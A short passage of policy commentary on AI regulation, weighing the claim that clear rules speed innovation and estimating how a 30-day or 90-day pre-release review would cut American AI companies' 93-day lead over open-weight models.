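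Abiri replies that good rules don't have to slow anyone down. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. The comparison suits certification, which a developer can pass sooner by testing better, but it is much less convincing for a speed limit, which works only if it slows companies down.

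A short review reduces the leader's advantage less than its critics suggest. If American companies delayed every release by 30 days, their 93-day public lead over the best open-weight model would shrink to about 63 days. The delays would not add up from one model to the next, because the companies could develop the next model during the review. A 90-day delay, the access period in early drafts of the executive order, would have eliminated almost the whole lead.
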